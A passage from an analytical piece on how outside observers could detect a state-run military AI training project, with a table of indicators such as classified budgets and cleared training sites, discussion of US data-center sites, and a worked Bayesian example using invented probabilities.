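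These changes might be easier to see than the reasons for them. Alibaba publishes financial results, and its cloud customers would notice a large loss of capacity. DeepSeek is private, but its regular open-weight releases would stop or become less frequent. Tighter American chip controls could also cause either change, so an analyst would look for several developers losing capacity at once while a state site gained it.

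### What would mark a military project

| Observation | Why it matters | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large increase in classified research money | Training frontier models is expensive, and a secret project has to pay for it somehow | Aircraft and satellites use the same kind of budget |
| An officer or defense official who sets the training schedule | The military decides what the model is for | The officer may manage only construction or security |
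| A site where staff need clearances to train models | The state treats the research itself as secret | The site may only run finished models on secret data |
| Rival developers' researchers under one program | The state has ended competition between them | The program may be for safety testing |
| A strong model that only the military receives | The public gets no product from the work | The developer may be holding it back for safety |

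A data center's location is weak evidence that the state controls the AI developed there. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The Air Force offered land on five bases. Satellite images of these sites would show fences, power lines and perhaps military police, but the data centers could belong to companies training AI for consumer products. Environmental reviews, leases and job advertisements would help show who uses them. An advertisement for researchers with security clearances to run pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, would be hard to explain without a secret training project. An advertisement for engineers with clearances to maintain an existing model would be weaker evidence, because an ordinary classified cloud could also need them.

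The observations are much stronger evidence together than separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prior probability of a military training project is 5%, and that a cleared training site would be visible in half of the cases with such a project but in 5% of the cases without one, where it might belong to a civilian intelligence agency. Seeing a site then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability to about 34%. If a military officer also controls what the site trains, and this is six times as likely at a military project's site as at any other cleared site, the probability rises to about 76%.
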